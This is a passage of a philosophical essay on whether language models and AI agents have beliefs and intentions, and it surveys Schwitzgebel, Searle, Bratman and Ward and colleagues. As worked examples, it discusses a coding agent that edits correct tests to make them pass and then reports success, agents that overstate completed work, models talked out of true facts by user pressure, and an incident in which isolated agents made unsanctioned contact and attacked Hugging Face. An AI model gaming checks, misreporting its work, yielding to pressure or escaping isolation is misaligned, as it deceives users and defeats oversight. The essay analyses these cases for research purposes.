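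Posłajko replies that knowing one of a person's beliefs tells us very little about what they will do. Of two people who believe that the sea is cold, one may stay on the beach while the other runs in because she enjoys cold water. He compares believers with heads of state. Some people really are heads of state, and diplomats need the category, but few interesting generalisations cover them all, because some hold only ceremonial office and others are close to dictators. He adds that people's success in predicting one another may come largely from mental processes that don't involve explicitly attributing beliefs. He admits that he hasn't proved that belief isn't a social natural kind.

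The sea example doesn't fully answer Zawidzki, because detectives consider what a suspect wants as well as what he believes. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted decisions from degrees of belief, which may also help Zawidzki's case. But Posłajko could reply that their success is unsurprising, because a state counts as a degree of belief only if it makes the matching bet more likely.

According to minimal non-realism, belief has no hidden essence that machines could lack, but Posłajko does not think this makes it easy for them to qualify as believers. He describes a robot, roughly a chatbot combined with a robotic vacuum cleaner, that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and uses its "beliefs" to reach goals that somebody has set for it. He doubts that it is a real believer, because it has no motives or plans of its own, and so its web of dispositions is too thin. He also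 thinks we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims. This adds a pragmatic standard to a theory of what belief is, which is consistent if, as he holds, nothing deeper fixes the boundaries of the concept.

### One verdict or several

Naturalising belief is meant to produce a single verdict on whether a machine has beliefs. Dretske, Fodor, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't offer their theories for different purposes, and at most one complete theory of what belief consists in can be right. But the existing theories imply different verdicts on the same machine.

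When a coding agent runs a test, reads that it failed and starts looking for the fault, the theories of content mostly imply that its internal state is about the failure. The agent's activations presumably carry information about the failure. The failure caused the message the agent read, through a short causal chain with no human author. If its developers trained it on whether its code passed tests, as they often do, training selected for tracking such failures. A structural theory could support the same conclusion if the activations mirror the relations among parts of the program, though it would need supplementing to determine which program they are about. The content of this state is less doubtful than that of a text-only model's state about cats.

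But the theories disagree about whether the agent believes the test failed. Stalnaker's definition suggests that it does, at least for the length of the session, if its behavior is stable enough. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, the answer depends on how the agent stores and revises information, which researchers only partly understand. Schwitzgebel would call this a borderline case of belief at best if the agent has no experiences. Posłajko would probably say no, because a user gave the agent its goal.

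Further experiments could show how stable the agent's conduct is and how it stores what it has read, but not whether belief requires experience, motives of one's own, or a certain kind of storage, because the theories differ on which of those findings would matter. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a system can meet many of the conditions to varying degrees. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner meets some of them slightly, and there may be no exact point at which they are met well enough.

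## Arguments that machines cannot believe anything, and the replies

Most theories of belief allow that a machine could have beliefs. Sceptics argue that today's language models, or machines of any kind, fail a condition that every believer must meet. They disagree about which condition, and each proposed condition implies its own standard of belief.

### Answers that change from one asking to the next

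One argument is that language models' output doesn't express beliefs because it is too inconsistent, whereas someone who believes a thing gives much the same answer whenever the subject comes up. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese on the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded correctly that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it was simply right or wrong. ChatGPT 4.5 was just as inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs, sometimes preferring waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes neither until he pressed it.

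The standard here is dispositional and constitutive, since a steady pattern of answers is part of believing. Schwitzgebel describes this pattern for belief\*, his term for belief without any commitment to experience. A model believes\* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese if it says so consistently when asked, says so when the fact matters to something else it is writing, and rarely denies it or pleads ignorance. It must also draw the obvious consequences, and keep all this up until it meets new evidence. He thought the models of early 2025 failed this test for manganese and waffles but did well enough on Paris being the capital of France. So even in his version, the argument from instability has to be made one proposition at a time and does not show that models believe nothing.

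Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the general form of this argument the *robustness strategy*. The argument starts from the premises that a system with some mental capacity should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, and that this system fails at one of them. It concludes that we should be less confident that the system has the capacity, because something else, such as memorised answers, may now explain its successes better. A tutor reasons this way when she doubts that a pupil can do arithmetic because he does well on her tests but no better than chance on other people's.

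The inference from a model's mistakes to its having no beliefs fails if something else explains the mistakes equally well. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and never see the letters, so its mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. Models have also stumbled on an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models still gave it when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. People have similar, predictable lapses. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, they readily say two, although Noah built it, and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

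Grzankowski and colleagues also ask how humanlike a machine's successes and failures have to be. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of belief, a machine without it fails the test, but if it is only a fact about human believers, its absence doesn't count against the machine. The robustness strategy doesn't establish which is true, so a sceptic who uses it has to defend a theory of belief separately.

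Explanations of a model's mistakes can end up excusing every mistake. The token explanation for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" is credible because anyone can test it by typing the letters with spaces between them, which should make the model count better. The manganese answer is harder to excuse. Claude may have named an element before it had counted, but it then gave two different atomic numbers for iron within a few lines.

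### Talking a model out of arithmetic

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Schwitzgebel's two questions on the models of 2026. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ran a harsher test. They looked for beliefs that support so many others that people usually protect them even when they can't answer an objection. They chose five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that the Moon landings were real and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

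In each conversation a user asserted the opposite, the model rejected it, and the user then applied pressure for up to 20 turns without offering any evidence about the fact itself. Some of the pressure was personal, such as the plea that partners should share their beliefs. The user also made the philosophical argument that the model can't be sure of anything because its convictions are only statistics from its training data, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued.

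All the October models eventually withdrew the fact they were defending, usually within three to eight turns. One of DeepSeek's models said that the Earth is flat after being invited to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data. Several of the February models resisted appeals to friendship and would let the conversation fail rather than withdraw the fact. Philosophical arguments worked better on them. They first conceded that their confidence was a matter of statistics, then applied this concession to the fact itself, and finally withdrew the fact.

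How bad this looks depends on the scoring. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a given turn if, in at least one of five runs, it either asserted the falsehood or suspended judgment. They did not count a model that admitted some doubt but still affirmed the fact. So a model that suspended judgment on whether 2 + 2 = 4 in one conversation out of five would get the same mark as one that asserted 2 + 2 = 5 in all five. In supplementary notes to an earlier version, they describe Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as resisting in all five subjects, but in the later version they report that the successor models eventually yielded. The verdict on the newest models in the study may therefore depend on how long one presses them and what one counts as yielding.

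Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through the same conversations. A student might well leave a seminar on scepticism saying that she suspends judgment on whether 2 + 2 = 4, and then split the lunch bill without hesitation. An obvious follow-up would be to ask the model to split a bill after it has given in. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether its internal representation of the fact changes when it gives in. They conclude only that the five propositions didn't behave like core beliefs under these conditions, and most of what people believe isn't core either.

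Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that consistency doesn't improve with size alone, though further training on code and mathematics raised it. But the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested were coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicted their decisions well. Testing with only one wording can also exaggerate a weakness. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* retested a reported failure of models to acknowledge users' mistaken beliefs, using nine models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The failure shrank or disappeared with some wordings.

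In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts that an audience member objected to a speaker's use of the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, but it is weaker if a model changes its answer about the shape of the Earth because a stranger asks it to be vulnerable, since most adults wouldn't change their minds for that reason.

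### "It only predicts the next word"

Another argument that machines lack beliefs is based on how a model works, regardless of how well it performs. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call the crudest version the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Similarly, a chatbot is a program for continuing text, but that doesn't show it is *just* a program for continuing text.

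More careful critics use what Grzankowski and colleagues call the *etiological strategy*. They cite the way a system was trained, or the mechanism that produces its output, to argue that the output is not evidence of any state of mind. Sometimes they argue that mental states are superfluous, since next-word prediction already explains why the assistant wrote "Tuesday" without a belief about Tuesday.

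The argument that a language model has no beliefs because its behavior can be explained mechanically works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting one means giving up the other, and is the better of the two. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that the explanations usually compete, any more than an account of a woman's neurons competes with her reasons for raising her arm. The training objective also rules out little, because predicting the next word can involve many different tasks. It allows a model to continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning, though whether a given model does so is a separate question.

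The mechanical explanation, that the model predicts the next word, fits any output and so predicts nothing in particular, although its simplicity makes it look better. Suppose a model passes the false-belief test with Sally's marble. If it keeps track of what people believe, it should also pass with new characters and a new hiding place. The mechanical explanation is compatible with a pass or a fail. A critic might say she predicts that the model will fail once someone changes the details. Grzankowski and colleagues correctly reply that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. The difference matters for the whole debate because the pattern-matching hypothesis is testable, and a critic who adopts it is again arguing from instability.

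They accept that the explanations compete in one case. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain and joy, so training on it plausibly explains why a model produces such descriptions, whether or not it feels anything. The same goes for the words "I believe". But with belief, there is also behavior to explain. For example, an assistant that thinks the meeting is on Tuesday also books the room and turns down the clashing invitation.

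Other critics argue that the way models are trained rules out mental states altogether. Bender and colleagues claimed in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on an intent to communicate or on any model of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This assumes a historical standard, under which a system understands language only if it learned it from people whose intentions it had to work out. Grzankowski and colleagues question whether models lack such a history, since later training rewards answers that people prefer, and a model might learn to produce them by representing what people want. They also say that cognitive science is too young for anyone to be confident that this history is necessary. Neither reply proves that models understand anything, but the burden of proof is on the critics who claim that models can't, and they haven't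 yet met it.

### Words without a world

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* illustrates the grounding objection with two children. One is impressed that an AI has learned what water is by reading. The other says that it understands only how words relate to one another, and that none of them connects to reality. The objection's premises are that a system trained on text alone learns only relations between words, that those relations never settle what any word stands for, and that a belief about water requires a state that stands for water. The standard is again constitutive, and it concerns where content comes from.

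Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. But when the other meets an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give her useful advice.

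The story makes both a forecast and a claim about meaning. The forecast now looks wrong, since chatbots give quite sensible advice about bears. The remaining claim is that such advice, however good, wouldn't be about bears from the machine's side. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that a text-only model has never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer, but they reject the objection, and several theories of content allow a connection to the world through what people have written. Someone blind from birth has many beliefs about rainbows that she learned from other people's words. But she has also touched, heard and smelled a great deal, so she isn't a perfect parallel for a system with no senses.

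The objection applies to one kind of training, not to all machines. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief requires bodily action in a shared world, a pure text model could never believe anything, but a robot might. His example is a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot returns to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. It would be hard to describe this without saying that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer.

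### Meaning on loan

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 implies that running a program would not be enough to make the nursing robot understand anything. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and by matching shapes he passes back answers that a native speaker might give, without understanding any of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand either. Adding a camera to the roof wouldn't change this, because it would only send the man more symbols.

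On this view, the symbols mean something to the people who write and read them but nothing to the system. Philosophers call this *derived* intentionality, the kind that a road sign has, and contrast it with the *original* intentionality of a thought. The argument needs three premises: belief requires original intentionality, a computer's states are symbols, and symbols have only the meaning that their users give them. The last premise is less secure than it looks, even for printed words, because Lederman and Mahowald found it hard to explain the names that a model invents.

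Dennett argues that human mental states have only derived meaning too. In his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, he imagines someone who wants to live to see a distant century and has herself frozen inside a robot built to protect her. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots with different interests. Its purposes all come from hers, so by Searle's standard its states have only derived meaning. But Dennett argues that natural selection built human beings as survival machines for their genes. If purposes that come from a maker give a robot's states only derived meaning, the same is true of human states, and derived meaning is evidently enough for belief.

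Searle's answer is that natural selection has no purposes, so nobody can have borrowed any from it, whereas engineers have purposes and lend them to machines. Dennett's robot example still supports a more modest point, that where a state came from is a separate question from what it now does for the system. A weather map does nothing with its isobars, but an assistant that has stored "Tuesday" will go on booking rooms for Tuesday even if no human ever reads its notes. That makes its state less like a road sign, though Searle would say that the machine still only behaves *as if* it meant something.

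Another reply, from Cappelen and Dever, is that Searle's Chinese room shows at most that fluent answers *can* occur without understanding. That possibility doesn't stop fluent answers from being evidence of understanding. If Jones is standing over a body with a knife in his hand, we suspect him, and the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us suspect him less. To show more, a sceptic has to say which feature the room lacks and then show that language models lack it too. Searle proposed the causal powers of the brain, but he left it to future science to say what they are.

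### Aims of one's own

Posłajko doubted that his talking vacuum cleaner was a real believer because it had no motives or plans of its own. The first premise of the argument, common to many theories, is that beliefs guide action towards what the believer wants, so a system that wants nothing has no use for beliefs. The other premises are that having an aim supplied by someone else doesn't count as wanting, and that all of a machine's aims are supplied this way. The standard is a rich version of dispositionalism, in which belief is part of a whole system of motives.

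The middle premise is doubtful because an ambition imposed by others can become one's own. A boy whose parents force him to practise the violin may grow up caring about little else. The ambition is then his because it has lasted, it shapes his other plans, and he would make sacrifices for it. By this standard, if a coding agent drops its goal as soon as the user types a new one, that goal was barely its own. Some dispositions are more stable. When the February models in the study by Sokol and colleagues let a user leave rather than agree that the Earth is flat, they were acting on a priority that the user hadn't given them and was trying to remove. Their developers may have given it to them, much as the parents chose the violin.

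An AI agent's aim is its own only if it outlasts the task the agent was given, so conduct that nobody ordered is weaker evidence of such an aim than it seems. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) recalls an incident in which OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, made contact on an unsanctioned message board, after which about 700 of them attacked the software platform Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to do this, but they could still have been serving a task they had been given, as when an employee told to win a contract resorts to bribery.

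### Belief without experience

According to the argument from consciousness, no machine believes anything, because to believe something is partly to be disposed to have certain experiences, and no machine has experiences.

In support of the first premise, Schwitzgebel says we care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees partly because we want to know what to buy her for her birthday, and partly because we want to know what she is quietly thinking about the new boyfriend who wears them. Suppose she says they are hideous and never buys any, but feels a private delight whenever she sees a pair, or inwardly hears only the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say she finds them hideous. But experience is only part of the pattern, so its absence doesn't rule out the rest. A system with all the right behaviour and no inner life would be at best an in-between believer, like someone who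 fits half the description of an extravert.

Another of Schwitzgebel's arguments creates a problem for this position. Suppose Trina believes that dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a very different internal architecture, merely "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what they have in common, and that word would soon replace the other two. Schwitzgebel uses this argument against theories that tie belief to a particular inner structure. But a conscious woman and an unconscious robot who would both return the dungarees also have a good deal in common, and a word for that would be useful too. He more or less accepts this consequence. "Belief\*" is such a word, and he expects people to drop the asterisk over time, so that "belief" gradually changes its meaning. His middle position is therefore a claim about how we use the word now, and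 he admits that it may come to look old-fashioned.

The premise that no machine has experiences is just as disputed. In the interview with Nautilus, Godfrey-Smith said that consciousness requires a nervous system with large-scale rhythmic activity of the kind an electroencephalogram records. He thinks the agents in the Hugging Face incident could be "cognitively extraordinary" without the beginnings of an inner life. If he is right, present systems feel nothing. But he also treats thinking and feeling as separable, as a defender of machine belief must. Schwitzgebel expects no agreement on machine consciousness for a long time, because every test for it relies on assumptions that some experts reasonably reject.

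Grzankowski and colleagues try to keep the question of belief separate from this dispute. Their *modest inflationism* treats everyday ascriptions of mental states as evidence that can be overturned, and gives them most weight for states that can be given an undemanding definition. On one such definition, which follows Fodor, a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causal role. They call such a state an *F-belief*, and propose as a working hypothesis that language models sometimes have F-beliefs, even if human belief turns out to involve more. One might object that anything believes if we define "belief" loosely enough. They answer that the conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a real kind of mental state, though one that requires little. This answer depends mainly on the claim that F-beliefs are mental, and the definition gives no argument for that claim to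 a critic who thinks they are just information processing.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They leave aside only consciousness. They begin with an observation anyone can make: when a user asks for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris.

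From there they argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and that whatever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions bring goals. They take these connections from how we reason about people, as when a teacher infers from a good exam that a pupil knows some French history, and don't claim that any of them hold by definition. They think it would be odd to accept only some of these steps. If Claude correctly tells Adam that Madrid is the capital of Spain and Adam denies that it knows this, he can't explain why it keeps getting such questions right and has no reason to consult it again.

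Cappelen and Dever use an evidential standard throughout. This protects their argument from Searle's objection, but it also lets a sceptic reverse their inferences. Someone convinced that a chatbot has no goals can infer that it has no intentions, so performs no actions, so never really answered the question about Paris. Cappelen and Dever recognise this move. The outcome then depends on whether the observation that the chatbot answered the question is more secure than the sceptic's reasons for denying that it has goals.

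To support it, they argue that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We rarely mistake an object such as a refrigerator for a thinker, or a person for an object. Pressed for a figure, they put our reliability well above 99 per cent. ELIZA fooled people only briefly. A company vice-president who didn't know he was typing to it lost patience after four of its sentences. They conclude that, since a great many people with long experience of chatbots now judge that chatbots say and believe things, we should accept this unless we find strong evidence against it.

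They suspect that this premise about detection is their most controversial, and it does seem to be the weakest step. A good record with neighbours and refrigerators tells us how reliable the skill is where fluent conversation and minds go together. Let $B$ mean that something has beliefs and $T$ that it talks as a believer would. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(\text{not }B \mid T)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{not }B)} \times \frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(T \mid \text{not }B)}.$$

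Suppose we start at even odds that something has beliefs, and that believers talk as if they have beliefs 95 per cent of the time. Among familiar objects without beliefs, perhaps one in a thousand would talk this way. Such talk is then 950 times as likely from a believer, and hearing it makes us about 99.9 per cent sure that the speaker has beliefs. But a sceptic may think that a system trained on human writing until it talks like people would talk this way 90 per cent of the time even if it had no beliefs. The ratio then falls to about 1.06, and our confidence rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. The sceptic hasn't shown that 90 per cent is the right figure, but we can't rule it out by pointing to our success in judging familiar objects.

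Cappelen and Dever address part of the problem in a footnote, where they consider whether we detect minds only by recognising people as people, which would make the skill useless for machines. They reply that we readily ascribe thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This shows that we don't rely on bodies, but we may still rely on conversation, which chatbots are trained to imitate. Agreement among many users that a chatbot has thoughts adds little evidence, because fluent talk that misleads one user will probably mislead the others in the same way. Nor can users find out a modern chatbot by talking to it for longer, as they could with ELIZA, because it doesn't run out of replies.

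Their argument is still useful against a sceptic who has no particular reason for doubt, because she must then say what machines lack. The arguments from grounding, derived meaning, aims and consciousness are attempts to do that.

### Which arguments better systems could answer

Better models could answer the objection from instability more readily than the other objections. A model that gave the same answers through rewordings, sceptical arguments and fresh conversations, and acted accordingly, would meet Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*, and the suspicion that it was only matching superficial patterns would fade. Its consistency would have to hold under pressures that the developers hadn't trained for, which is Sokol and colleagues' test of whether a future model's firmness is more than resistance to familiar tricks.

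The objections that machines lack grounding and that they lack aims of their own each have two versions, only one of which a system could answer through its abilities or behaviour. If belief requires perception and action, cameras, tools and limbs meet the requirement. If the objection is that present systems are too compliant, aims that persisted when nobody was asking for them would answer it. But if having aims of one's own means that nobody else put them there, no artefact can ever qualify, whatever it does. Similarly, if understanding requires a certain history, giving better answers doesn't meet the requirement, because it doesn't change how the system learned.

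Better behaviour cannot answer the objections from derived meaning and consciousness, because the thought experiments behind them already assume that the machine behaves perfectly. The man in Searle's room, for example, never gives a wrong answer. A widely accepted theory of which physical processes produce experience would help with the consciousness objection, since engineers could then look for those processes in a machine. The result would depend on how the machine is built, regardless of how well it converses.

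## Whether intention needs a standard of its own

A machine could meet every condition for belief and still intend nothing, if it hadn't settled on doing anything. Tests for belief can easily miss this, because they check how a system represents a fact and whether its answers and decisions fit that representation. Smolin and Wilder, for example, studied one decision at a time. To find out what a system intends, an observer needs to know what it has settled on doing and how it would proceed if circumstances changed.

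### What an intention adds to belief and desire

On one simple view, intention needs no separate standard, because someone acts intentionally when they want a result, believe the action will bring it about, and act because of both. Donald Davidson defended a version of this view in 1963. It fits many everyday actions, such as Frankish's example of answering a question to help someone. If the view is right, a researcher who could measure a system's beliefs and desires would need little else to tell whether it acts intentionally.

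The view works less well for actions not yet taken. Suppose a woman would enjoy either of two concerts on Friday equally and knows how to get tickets for both. She doesn't intend to go to either until she picks one. Picking may not change her opinion of the concerts, but she will then buy one ticket and turn down an invitation to dinner that night. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people also intend to do things they don't want to do, such as exercise. Davidson himself later accepted that intentions for the future need their own account.

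In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman based such an account on what happens after a choice. He held that an intention commits the agent to a course of action, so the agent has to work out the means and stops considering plans that conflict with it. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, illustrates this with a walk to the bakery. Someone who intends to go can plan to stop at the shop next door and to have a sandwich the next day, but she can't plan to buy more than she can carry. She also doesn't reconsider at every corner, which saves thought but means she may walk past a better bakery.

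Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. A man may want to spend all of Saturday at the seaside and also to spend it in the mountains, but he makes a mistake if he intends to do both.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), began with actions instead of plans. She argued that an action is intentional if a "Why?" question that asks for the agent's reason applies to it. A man sawing a plank might answer "to make a shelf" or "for no particular reason". But if he says he didn't know that the plank was Smith's, he rejects the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" His action is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". Anscombe's test is useful for machines too, but a chatbot can produce a fluent answer to almost any "Why?", so an observer has to check whether the answer matches what led to the action.

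### Intended, foreseen or merely produced

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. He knows the fire will destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend that. Bratman's account explains why. Bob has to work out how to get the money, and if the insurer rejects his claim, he will probably appeal. He doesn't have to work out how to destroy the car, and if Alice drives it away before he lights the match, he won't go after it.

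The law sometimes counts foreseen results as intended. Ward and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The deaths of the people on board are an almost certain side effect, so the bomber *indirectly* intends them even if he would have preferred the plane to be empty. People therefore already use a broader standard of intention to assign blame than they need to explain what someone was trying to do.

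A system can also have the function of producing a result that it doesn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. Researchers trained an agent to collect it, then moved the coin, and the agent ran on to the end of the level without it. Collecting the coin was the purpose of the training, but the agent had learned to do something else. A second agent, trained with the coin in many different places, went after it wherever it was.

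### A coding agent that edits the tests

Suppose a program calculates delivery charges, and twelve tests each check the charge for one parcel, but two of them fail. A user tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The agent replaces the two correct charges in the test file with the wrong ones that the program produces, and reports, "All tests now pass."

An AI system that changes failing tests so that they pass may know that the tests are right and change them because that is the easiest way to get a pass. It may instead believe that the tests are out of date and need correcting. Or training that rewarded any pass may have left it with a habit of editing failing tests, which has the function of producing passes but involves no plan. The system changes the tests intentionally in at least the first two cases, but most people would say that it intends to cheat only in the first.

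To decide whether she can trust the agent with the next job, the user needs to know that it altered the tests, that it had some grasp of what they were for, and whether it told her what it had done. If it had read an instruction to leave the tests alone, she can fairly say that it cheated. She would probably also care about skill and awareness, which experiments by Malle and Knobe, described by Bridewell, found to be part of the everyday idea of intentional action. A beginner who aims three darts at the bullseye and hits it once does so by luck rather than skill. Similarly, if the agent had run a program to tidy up the project and the program happened to delete the failing tests, she would call the pass an accident, even though the agent had been trying to make the tests pass.

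Researchers also ascribe motives to AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates these systems, did so for the agents in its August 2026 inquiry into an incident at OpenAI. To justify ascribing a motive, a researcher needs to know which explanation predicts what the agent does when the situation changes. For example, we expect a driver whose usual road is blocked to find another route. Similarly, the researcher could block the coding agent by making the test file read-only, or change the setup so that editing the file no longer helps.

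| Change to the task | It edits the tests as a means to a pass | It thinks the tests are out of date | It edits failing tests by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test file is read-only | Looks for another shortcut, such as writing the expected charges into the program | Tells the user that two tests look wrong | Tries the same edit again, or stops |
| Only a separate, hidden set of tests counts | Drops the edit and repairs the program | Still corrects the tests | Still edits the tests |
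| A price list shows that the tests are right | Still edits the tests | Repairs the program | Still edits the tests |

Each explanation predicts a different column, but one row may not tell them apart. An agent might have a second habit of writing expected answers into programs, which would look like replanning. The researcher should therefore try several unfamiliar obstacles. If the agent keeps finding new routes to the same result and abandons each one when it stops helping, habit is a poor explanation.

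The agent's own announcements are weaker evidence. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites studies in which agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, or overstated how much work they had completed. Evidence from inside the network may help. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model writing code for several tasks kept an internal encoding of an intent. The encoding gradually faded, and the model released it towards the end. A researcher could look for a similar encoding before the agent's first edit. To count as a commitment in Bratman's sense, however, the encoding would have to last and also keep the agent from reconsidering options it had already ruled out.

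A philosopher could accept all the predictions in the first column and still ask whether the agent intended anything. If intention is only belief and desire working together, the agent probably did. Bratman's account also requires commitment to a plan, and an agent that worked out the best next step from scratch after every test run might behave the same way without that commitment. Under Anscombe's test, it matters whether the agent had a reason of its own to give or only produced a plausible one afterwards. Someone who thinks a believer must have its own goals could add that a passing result was the user's goal rather than the agent's. More test runs would not resolve these disagreements.

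### A formal criterion

Ward and colleagues propose a definition of intention that applies to software as well as people. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them.

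In a simplified form of their notation, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and let $\hat{\pi}$ be some other policy it could have followed. $U$ is the agent's utility, a number for how good the result is from its point of view. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if, for some $\hat{\pi}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is the average utility of what the agent does. The right side is the average utility of the alternative if $Y$ turned out as it does under $\pi$. The inequality must also fail if we remove any part of $Y$. This excludes side effects, such as the newsletter that arrives after somebody donates to a charity. The full definition also lets the agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not others, so that it does not count as intending results that would have happened by chance.

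Suppose a pass is worth 10 to the coding agent, the effort of editing the tests subtracts 1, and leaving the project alone takes no effort. Editing then gives the agent 9, and leaving the project alone gives it 0. If the tests were going to pass anyway, the agent would do better to leave the project alone, which would give it 10, so it intends the pass. It also intends the change to the test file as a means, because if somebody else had made the change, the agent could have had the pass without any effort.

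By this criterion, the agent doesn't intend the user to believe falsely that the program works. If she were certain to believe that anyway, leaving the project alone would still give the agent 0, because the tests would still fail. A second agent might make the same edit but get its 10 from the user's belief, valuing a pass only as a way to produce that belief. If she were going to believe the program worked anyway, this agent would get 10 for doing nothing, so by the same criterion it does intend to mislead her.

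The first agent may still have cheated. A student who copies answers in an exam usually wants a good mark and has no wish to break a rule. We say that he intended to cheat because he copied on purpose and knew that copying was against the rules. The criterion can establish what the coding agent was trying to achieve, but the agent intended to cheat only if it also knew what the tests were for. A standard for intention therefore has to be used with a standard for belief.

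An observer can't look up an agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. The observer fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best for it, however its environment changes, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. In one demonstration, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user said "banana" without any hint, GPT-4 stopped, but when the user said "apple", it kept hinting. On the behavioural definition, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

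The behavioural version applies very widely, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so it would seem to intend a warm room. The coding agent with a mere habit would also pass, since it edits nothing when no test fails. Ward and colleagues say the definition is more appropriate the better the system's behaviour can be described as the choices of a rational agent. This is a reason to test a system with the changes in the table, and not only with a guaranteed pass.

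Telling a system that an outcome is fixed can also change its behaviour for other reasons. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was until he named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling a coding agent that its tests will pass whatever it does might make it suspect that someone is checking its honesty.

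A later proposal, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), treats intention as a matter of degree, measured by how close an agent's policy is to the best one for reaching a goal. This allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, perhaps because their training ended too soon. But editing the tests may be close to the best policy both for getting a pass and for misleading the user, so to tell these goals apart, the researcher would still need situations in which they require different actions.

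*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses agents that learn from rewards without any model of the world, and so can't predict what their actions will do. It argues that they may still have intentions, citing a definition that Quillien and German tested against ordinary people's judgments, under which an agent intended a result if its attitude towards the result caused that result. Even the coding agent's habit might count as an intention under this definition, if the habit amounts to an attitude in favour of passing, but it wouldn't count under Bratman's.

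*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the criterion of Ward and colleagues but applies it to a system's design. It counts an outcome as intentional if causing that outcome is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This test seems to confuse intention with function, because it implies that the first CoinRun agent intended to collect the coin it ran past. The test may be a good way to decide what the developers intended.

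### List's argument from explanation

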